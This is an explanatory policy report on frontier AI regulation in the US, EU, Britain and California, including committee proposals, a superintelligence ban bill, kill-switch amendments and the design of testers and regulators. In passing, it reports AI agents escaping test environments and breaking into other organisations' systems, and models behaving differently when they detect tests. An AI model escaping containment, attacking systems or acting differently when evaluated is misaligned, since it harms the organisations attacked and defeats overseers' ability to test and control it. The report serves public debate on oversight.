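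The elections made some federal AI law more likely but not certain. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past opponents in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A strict AI law would therefore need a few Republican votes in the Senate even if Trump signed it, and many more in both chambers if he vetoed it. He has opposed regulating the industry. Neither bill had become law by early December, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January would have to be reintroduced.

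The two parties are not completely divided over AI. Lawler is a Republican, and in November members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen people. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further than either bill and called for the government to have the power to stop the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

### OpenAI asks for regulation

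Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September 2026. The company had disclosed the Hugging Face attack less than two months earlier. Developers have a good reason to want such a law, since it would bind their competitors too.

OpenAI may also have less flattering motives. A weak national law could override stricter ones in California and New York. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and has campaigned against a patchwork of state AI laws. OpenAI's preferred evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot punish anyone. A company under investigation may also want to look responsible.

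These motives can all exist at once, and none of them determines whether a particular rule is good. OpenAI's position on details such as those in the FRONTIER Act will be more informative than its general support for regulation. The sceptics will have been mostly wrong if OpenAI accepts outside audits, penalties large enough to matter and the survival of stricter state laws, and right if it lobbies against all three.

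### Does a law on AI go out of date too quickly?

A law that specifies technical details can become outdated before anyone enforces it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, was meant to identify a few exceptional models, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, had counted more than 30 above it by mid-2025. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold.

The threshold can also miss a capable model. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, competed with some of the best models available at the time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the EU's threshold.

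But the AI Act's drafters expected this. Recital 111, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls 10²⁵ an initial threshold and says it should change as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can change it without reopening the whole Act, and can also designate a model such as DeepSeek-V3 individually. The duties are general. A developer has to use whatever tests are up to date at the time, and the code of practice explains what that involves.

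This solves much of the problem but makes the law somewhat less certain. A company can easily check whether it has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it may reasonably disagree with officials about whether its tests are up to date. The objection is therefore a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but only a weak argument against having a statute at all.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

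Compliance costs usually hurt small firms more, because they spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over fewer sales. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, and the shares of Google and Facebook grew.

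But the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, whereas the main frontier AI duties apply only to the largest training runs. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second, reaching the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million in computing, and reaching California's about $140 million. Companies that can spend $140 million on one model can afford to write a safety report. A well-funded start-up might cross the EU's threshold, so the objection has more force there.

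The signatures on the EU code don't fit the objection very well either. Mistral, a French company far smaller than its American rivals, signed all of it, while Meta, one of the world's largest companies, refused. Mistral may still find compliance harder than Google does. California's revenue threshold creates the reverse problem, because a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the state's duties.

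### Will developers leave or withhold products?

Some companies have kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that could handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Having fewer models to choose from harms European businesses, particularly if competitors elsewhere can use the withheld ones.

Other companies threatened with losing a large market have adapted. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and more ways for users to object. The leading American developers have kept selling their models in the EU since enforcement of the AI Act began, even though they now risk fines of hundreds of millions of euros.

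Anthropic's Mythos is a harder case for supporters of regulation. In the spring of 2026 Britain's AISI tested the model under a voluntary arrangement, while the Commission was still negotiating for access after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Good relations with Anthropic had given Britain access that the EU, with the world's most detailed AI law, did not yet have. But the Commission's power to demand access did not begin until August, so the episode shows the weakness of a law that officials could not yet enforce. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cyber model unprompted.

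In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all its users because of an American export-control order, not a safety statute. A government without a frontier AI law can still pressure a company into withholding a product, and the company has less chance to prepare for an improvised order than for a published rule.

### Can one country's law reach a foreign developer?

The EU's rules apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers based outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to name a local agent. The European Commission has sent questions to American and Chinese companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered them.

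Laws are harder to enforce against a company that does not need the market. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition firm with no offices in the EU, received data protection fines of €20 million each in France, Italy and Greece and €30.5 million in the Netherlands, and largely ignored them. Frontier developers have much more to lose in Europe than Clearview did. But if a company publishes an open-weight model and then leaves, officials cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

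Another government can also obstruct enforcement. The EU's testing of Mythos took months after the American export controls, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. A fine on Anthropic would not help if Washington had forbidden the company to cooperate. The Trump administration can also apply political pressure. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". The Commission would probably expect a similar response to a fine on OpenAI.

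A country's law can bind a foreign developer only to the extent that the developer needs the country's customers and the developer's own government tolerates the law. With about 450 million people, the EU can test how much developers need its customers and how much their governments will tolerate. It is also seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that officials think the American elections have made such an agreement more likely.

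## Why has Britain not passed a frontier AI law?

Labour promised a law for frontier AI developers before winning the July 2024 general election. By early December 2026, under its second prime minister, it had not introduced a bill. Ministers first planned a narrow bill, then a much larger one, and by March 2026 the AI minister was saying the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed no more legal powers. After AI agents broke into several organisations that summer, two parliamentary committees called for a law, and one MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

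### The promise and the delays

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the coming session of Parliament. Ministers did not name a bill.

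In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year. It would have made developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and given AISI more independence from ministers. In February 2025 The Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that the bill would not appear before the summer, partly because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and that it would not be ready until the next parliamentary session.

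Peers had just fought the government for months over copyright during debates on a separate data bill, so Kyle had a political reason to include copyright in the AI bill. But this meant that a law on testing a few models had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the music, publishing and film industries.

In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for tighter AI rules in a campaign run by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the science department replied that Britain already regulated AI and that its framework could keep pace with the technology. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of prohibition blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

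The 2026–27 session began without an AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker complained that waiting had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan sounded more open to a law after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. He told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He did not say how ministers would decide whether that had happened.

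In October he promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had introduced in November 2025. The next day, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would compare the bill's new protections with the evidence it heard, including on how companies test for safety and report incidents.

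The bill is an awkward place for rules on frontier AI because its duties fall mainly on the likely victims of an attack. As introduced, it updated cyber security duties for operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, and extended them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. All of these organisations would have to notify a regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's laboratory and broke into a British water company, the water company would have to report it, but the developer might not have to.

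### Do ministers' reasons hold up?

Ministers most often talk about growth. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Narayan began his reply with new AI growth zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). But the law Labour promised would cover a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign, so most British AI firms would have no new duties, though they could still suffer if a developer withheld its best model from Britain. Narayan has told the human-rights committee, in a session transcribed by UK Parliament, that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off. If he is right, the government's interest in growth is a reason to write a good law rather than avoid one.

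The industry argues that AI products keep changing after release, so a law that approved a product once, in its final form, would suit them badly. *AI & Human Rights*, an article by lawyers at the firm Brabners (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), reports a wider worry in the technology sector that excessive regulation could stifle innovation. In a Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker who praised the previous Conservative government's record objected that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed measures while ministers left them "in a state of flux". After two years of hints, that complaint is fair, but ministers could end the uncertainty just as well by publishing a bill as by promising never to legislate.

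Ministers also value flexibility. Narayan told the human-rights committee that he doubted static regulation would suit AI, and in March 2026 he said that AISI needed no extra statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, according to Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*. Parliament can act quickly, and it passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020. But that act mostly gave new powers to existing ministers and public bodies, whereas an AI regulator would first have to find staff who can judge a frontier model. The government has also been slow to legislate in this area. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament more than a year after its introduction.

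The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety more quickly, without another act. Westminster Brief records that a minister pointed to it in May when an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The powers mainly concern illegal AI-generated content, including content from chatbots, and Rough found that ministers had not used them by mid-October.

The government also argues that Britain should regulate most AI where people use it. Narayan repeated this argument in April, in a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, when an MP asked about independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive abilities. The approach works well enough for a diagnostic tool, because the medicines regulator knows what a hospital needs. It doesn't work for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during the company's own tests. Nobody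 was using the model as a product, so there was no point of use to regulate.

Ministers have said much less about Washington. The main evidence that they delayed a law to please the Trump administration comes from the anonymous sources of February 2025, though Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration that month is consistent with this. If this was the plan, Britain got less than it hoped for. It had no frontier AI law in September 2026, and the White House reportedly still asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. The delay may still have helped, since Trump's threats against the EU over its technology fines suggest that a law might have made relations worse.

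The remaining explanation is that the government fears losing developers' cooperation. Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Within weeks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its first partners without giving AISI access, so avoiding regulation does not guarantee cooperation.

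In September, OpenAI weakened this argument further by calling for mandatory rules. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, the company wants independent assessments and rules on when development should slow down or stop. Ministers will find it harder to say that any binding rule would drive developers away when one of the largest developers is asking for such rules.

The law's low priority and the government's indecision explain the delay at least as well as any of these arguments. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week, said Andy Burnham had taken office as prime minister to deal with "domestic kitchen-table issues". In October, the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Kyle had the same difficulty in 2025,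 when his narrow bill became a comprehensive one.

### The business committee's case for a law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed British proposal in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The committee has seven Labour MPs (including the chair, Liam Byrne), two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

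The committee argued that regulation would help growth rather than hinder it. It calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, using the top of an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The bottom of the range would give roughly £120 billion. The MPs argued that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI enough to use it, and that recent escapes from test environments have damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the OECD figures measure what AI might add to the economy, not how much faster a cautious business would adopt it if there were a regulator.

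On 13 October the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and government officials. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from speaking up. The companies said they would not release an unsafe model, but MPs found that they use different safety thresholds and that each decides for itself whether its models meet them.

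The committee also cited the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack planning and biological weapons. It listed ten gaps in Britain's protections. The table shows each gap, the present position and the change the committee recommended.

| Gap | What exists now | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Each developer sets its own limits | Ministers would set them, using AISI's evidence and answering to Parliament |
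| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with AISI | A legal power to obtain access |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Outside tests with the developer's permission | The regulator could require verification, and developers would have to give evaluators meaningful access |
| Training, testing and internal use | Developers' own controls | Rules on containment, and a power to pause high-risk training or tests |
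| Safety evidence before release | Reports that developers choose to publish | Compulsory assessments of high-risk systems, with independent scrutiny |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on frontier developers | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop | No frontier AI regulator | The regulator could delay or ban a release, or suspend a service |
| Releases that nobody can reverse | Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights | Stronger safeguards before publication |
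| Liability and redress | General law on negligence, contracts and faulty products | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and routes to compensation or other remedies |
| Whistleblowers | General employment law | Protected channels for people who report AI dangers |

The rules on training and internal use would add most to what AISI can do today, because the summer's escapes happened before release. A duty to report near misses would also help. When a model gets out of its test environment but harms nobody, the developer does not currently have to share what it learns, even though every other developer needs to know it.

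Existing statutes can leave gaps, as the general law on whistleblowing does. British workers have some protection when they report a danger to health and safety, and stronger protection when they report it to an official body that Parliament has approved for that kind of complaint. No such body exists for most AI dangers. Even if one did, British law would probably not help an employee in San Francisco.

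The committee's plan would require developers to repeat their safety assessment after any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. This partly addresses the industry's complaint that AI products keep changing. It would also create work with every major update, and how much work would depend on which systems ministers designated as high-risk and which changes they counted as material.

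### Five approaches and one hard limit

The committee did not think that any single kind of law would be enough, and recommended combining five approaches:

- **Targeted rules** would deal with known risks, such as a model that helps someone attack a power station.
- **A duty to prevent harm** would make developers responsible for dangers that no specific rule covers. British employers have had a similar general duty towards their workers since 1974.
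- **Digital rights** would give people protection and a remedy when an AI system treats them badly.
- **Criminal offences** would punish people who misuse a model to cause harm.
- **An international convention** would cover developers and models that British law cannot easily reach.

It makes sense to combine the five approaches. A targeted rule is easy to enforce but misses new dangers, while a general duty covers them but leaves companies unsure what they must do. Criminal law punishes a person who uses a model to steal money, but does little when a model does something nobody intended. But agreeing on all five would be hard. Labour's first plan failed to reach Parliament even though it dealt with only a few companies, so ministers might do better to start with incident reporting and access than to wait until all five are ready.

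The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could pause a training run at Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but it could not stop one in California. Like the EU, it could influence foreign companies mainly because they want to sell in its market. It would have even less control over Chinese open-weight models, which the committee expects to spread widely because they are cheap and easy to adopt.

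The MPs want the government to publish its goals for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, with named ministers and milestones. They insist that waiting for an international agreement should not delay safeguards at home.

### The human-rights committee's wider bill

Two months earlier another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a much broader law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, is mostly about systems that people already meet in daily life. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, heard about sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

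The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main legal complaint is that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A council that buys an AI tool may not be able to examine the underlying model, but it has to deal with the consequences when the tool discriminates. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee adds that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release.

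The committee wants duties to be heavier for higher-risk systems. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, to a degree that depends on its role. Parliament would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, after a public consultation on the details. A single statutory body would set codes of practice, monitor harms and impose sanctions.

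Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one body could know enough about every sector, since AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a law firm. The objection is weaker for frontier models because one specialist team could follow all the main developers.

The two committees agree that voluntary testing is not enough, but they are trying to solve partly different problems. A law limited to frontier developers would do little for a worker wrongly accused by a simple scoring system, and a law covering every AI system in Britain would take far longer to write. A government that wants to delay can cite this disagreement, although it could pass two laws. The government's reply to the human-rights committee was due by 14 November.

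### Banning superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human-rights committee, introduced a separate and more drastic proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. The bill, which ControlAI drafted, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also require the monitoring and restriction of "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to such a system, and commit the country to seeking an international ban. TechRadar counted more than 70 MPs and peers who supported a prohibition.

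According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence by its possible effect. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the human authorities responsible. This definition avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, but nobody could safely test whether a finished system met it. In practice, the ban would therefore operate through the controls on precursors, which might cover specialised chips or large training runs, and ministers would need to set the threshold somewhere below superintelligence.

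A sceptical article in UnHerd (2026) argued that humanity will probably survive AI because it has already survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. Past disasters are weak evidence about AI, which could respond to people's attempts to stop it in a way that a volcano cannot. A better objection to a British ban is that it would leave American and Chinese developers free to continue until other countries agreed to join.

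The government refused to support Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons listed the bill for its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. Backbench bills share a small number of Fridays, and most of those without government support run out of time or fall when one MP objects. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had expected the bill to get little further. MPs often introduce such bills to put pressure on ministers, and the government had already had to state a position in response to Sobel's.

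### The "kill switch" amendments

Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers emergency powers. A secretary of state could, as a last resort, order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. Ministers could also close premises.

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This objection holds for a model on an American server and for open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It is less convincing for an AI agent running in a British data centre and attacking a hospital, because a shutdown there could limit the damage even if copies of the model remained abroad.

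The power to order a shutdown would have its own dangers, since a large data centre may also run services that hospitals and banks need. Ministers would have to know which machines to turn off, and closing a whole site might do more harm than the attack. These are reasons to draft the power carefully and practise using it. The Lords can pass an amendment against the government's wishes, but the government can normally use its large Commons majority to remove it.

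### What the public wants

British voters would probably support a law. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 adults for ControlAI, 87% said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release, and 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

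ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, and few people will object to a company proving that its product is safe when the question mentions no drawbacks. The lower figure for a ban suggests that people were not just agreeing with everything. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, do not campaign for one and got similar results from a survey of 3,513 people in late 2024. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk to the public.

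Both surveys came before the escapes and cyberattacks of 2026, so support may now be higher. But neither measured how people rank AI regulation against hospitals or the cost of living. A government can postpone a popular law for years if few people would change their vote over it, and that seems to be roughly what happened.

### Where the government stands

Burnham's position has changed more than his plans for legislation. On 30 November he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Pressure on him had grown during the month, when the National Cyber Security Centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for more international cooperation on testing new models.

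Three of Burnham's four guardrails overlap with the business committee's report: human control, openness about incidents and independent checks. But he presented the guardrails as the basis for an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's account of his plans included requests to the companies and an offer of AISI's expertise to them and to other countries, but no frontier AI bill.

The government has by convention until 18 January 2027 to answer the business committee. It could accept the case for incident reporting and amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament, to require developers to report incidents. A separate regulator would need a new act. Even if ministers introduced a bill to create one early in the next session, Parliament might still be debating it when G20 leaders arrive in Manchester in November 2027.

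## Should the body that tests models also regulate them?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to create a frontier AI regulator separate from the AI Security Institute (AISI). The European Union instead put its testers and enforcers in one office. California is relying on private firms that the state will approve and developers can choose to hire. The choice affects how much developers tell the testers, how quickly anyone can stop a dangerous release, and who is likely to notice when a regulator makes a mistake.

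### Five designs

Governments and campaigners have built or proposed five main arrangements:

- **A technical institute without powers.** AISI works this way now. A joint position paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), recommended making it legally independent of ministers but not a regulator.
- **An institute with a right of access.** Developers have to let the institute test their models, but it cannot punish them or block a release. The narrow bill that Peter Kyle planned in 2024 would have come close to this.
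- **A regulator with its own testers.** The EU's AI Office is the main example, and ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into one.
- **A separate regulator that uses the institute's findings.** Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits.
- **Private verifiers approved by the state.** California's new law takes this approach.

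A law can make an institute permanent without making it a regulator. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier British plan to give AISI a statutory basis to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. ControlAI's briefing cites a similar promise to support its own proposal, but the two plans would give AISI very different powers.

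### The case for keeping testers and enforcers apart

Developers may tell more to a body that cannot fine them. Xander Davies leads a team at AISI that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Companies might be less helpful if such findings could lead to penalties. The Tony Blair Institute argues that becoming a regulator would undermine AISI's position as a trusted technical body.

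American aviation offers some support for this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, asked NASA to run a confidential reporting scheme because it expected pilots to be more open with an agency that could not take away their licences.

But developers also volunteer some information to regulators, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the EU after their agents escaped. Separating testing from regulation encourages openness only if AISI can keep some findings to itself. If it had to pass every finding to a regulator, developers would have just as much reason to be guarded with AISI. A law could limit that duty to severe dangers, so that companies could still discuss ordinary flaws in private.

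Enforcement can also interfere with science. A regulator needs stable tests so that it treats companies equally and can defend its decisions in court, whereas scientists need to replace a test once it becomes easy for models, as AISI did when it built the Zero Energy cyber range. And if a test result can block a release, developers have a reason to train their models for that test, which makes the result less informative.

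A body that has approved a model may be slower to admit that it missed something than an institute with no approval decision to defend. Congress acted on this reasoning in 1974, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The board is probably the best-known example of a technical body with a right of access and no power to punish. It can demand evidence after a plane crash and criticise the FAA's decisions, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

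### The case for combining them

Few people know how to test a frontier model, so a new British regulator would probably try to hire some of AISI's staff. If a quarter left, AISI might have to drop some of its tests, and the regulator might still have too few experts to follow every developer. A regulator that hired no specialists would be worse off, because it could not judge a technical dispute between AISI and a company.

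Developers can also ignore a finding that has no legal force. In October 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, the AI minister, Narayan, told companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control its risks, but he could not compel them. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

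Handing a case from one body to another also takes time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only shortly before its release. If a separate regulator had then needed a week to understand a worrying result, the model could have been on sale before the regulator decided anything. AISI could reduce this delay by briefing the regulator while tests were still running.

The shortage of experts is a good argument for combining testing and regulation now, though it should weaken as more people learn to do the work. The other two arguments are less decisive, because a separate regulator would also give findings legal force and could act quickly under a well-written law. The benefits of separation also depend on details, especially what the institute has to pass on to the regulator.

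### The lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission

People who want regulators to be independent often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 Congress told it both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from accidents.

The commission's enthusiasm for new reactors affected what it published. In 1957 it estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. Researchers who updated the study in 1964 and 1965 concluded that an accident at a larger reactor could be much worse, but the commission did not release their work until 1973.

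The commission's regulators also relied for much of their safety research on the division that developed reactors. In the early 1970s, small-scale experiments in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The division's head was more interested in developing a new type of reactor. Some of the commission's own experts said at public hearings that they doubted its cooling rules were strict enough.

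Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new energy research agency took over the development of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection. This separated regulation from promotion, but the Act also brought regulators and safety researchers closer together by giving the new regulator its own research office. The case is therefore weak support for keeping AI testers separate from an AI regulator.

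The old American arrangement is a better warning about where AISI sits now. The Cabinet Office is responsible both for AISI and for getting the public sector to use more AI. Making AISI a regulator inside that department would worsen the conflict between these roles, while making it an independent regulator would largely remove the conflict. South Korea's science ministry is closer to the old American arrangement because it both promotes AI companies and enforces the law on them.

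The American government largely developed nuclear power and employed many of the leading experts, whereas AI companies usually know more about their models than any government does. A power station also takes years to build and stays in one place, so officials have far more time to examine it than they have for a model due for release within days.

Having a separate regulator did not solve every problem in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve the construction of a new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Some critics blame the commission's lack of responsibility for the benefits of nuclear energy, though high costs and weak demand probably explain much of the gap.

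### Testers and regulators in medicine

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has employed both testers and enforcers since 2013. Its laboratory, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, tests batches of vaccines before manufacturers can sell them. Other MHRA staff study the results of clinical trials and decide whether to license a medicine.

Having one body test and regulate worked well for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. The MHRA examined trial data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, while its laboratory prepared its tests. The agency authorised the vaccine on 2 December 2020, two weeks after the companies announced their final trial results. Two separate bodies might have been as quick, but they would have had to coordinate between organisations.

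The American painkiller Vioxx shows the danger of having a regulator review its own approvals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but the FDA and the manufacturer, Merck, did not agree on a new label until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told a Senate committee that the office that had approved a drug was often the main obstacle to acting on evidence against it. FDA managers disputed his account. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order label changes and further studies, but left approval and safety monitoring in the same agency.

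An AI regulator could not simply copy these methods. Drug companies normally spend years on trials before they apply for a licence, and every batch of an approved medicine should be the same, but a developer can change a model within days. AI models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested, a problem that does not arise with vaccines. No regulator could recall an open-weight model the way the MHRA can recall a faulty batch of medicine. A licence to sell a model would also not cover a developer's own tests.

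### Private verifiers in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. It passed the California Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets out how approval will work:

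1. An auditor applies with evidence of its qualifications and an account of the tests and methods it intends to use.
2. The agency considers whether the auditor has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.
3. An approved verifier may charge a developer market rates, but its fee must not depend on the result.
4. Each year it reports its methods to the agency and the legislature, along with any relevant changes to its funding or governance.
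5. The agency can suspend or end its approval. The grounds it must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only people and firms on a state register may sell or carry out audits covered by the law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier version would have banned them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards.

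No developer has to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an earlier check of the system against an approved standard by a verifier or other auditor is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Older summaries of SB 813 describe a stronger incentive because the March 2025 version would have protected developers from civil claims over certified models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

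Dropping that protection removed the serious danger that a developer could escape liability by choosing the most lenient verifier, but it also removed the best commercial reason to hire a verifier. Some developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers.

Legislators also dropped a proposed commission that would have set minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every use of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, the agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

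Other legislators want to make audits compulsory. The same committee analysis describes an Illinois bill that would require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a draft federal bill that would require an audit twice a year by a federally licensed verifier. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Business groups that opposed AB 1405 reasonably objected to moving too fast, because the profession barely exists and has few agreed standards, though California's rules could help create them.

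Payment is a harder problem, since a verifier that depends on a few large developers for its income may hesitate to fail one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that AI regulation follow the FAA's example, with compulsory outside tests and a power to block releases. But the FAA's record is also a warning about relying on the companies a regulator oversees. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Outside verifiers should be more independent than a company's own staff. Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding, so that no verifier relies on a single developer.

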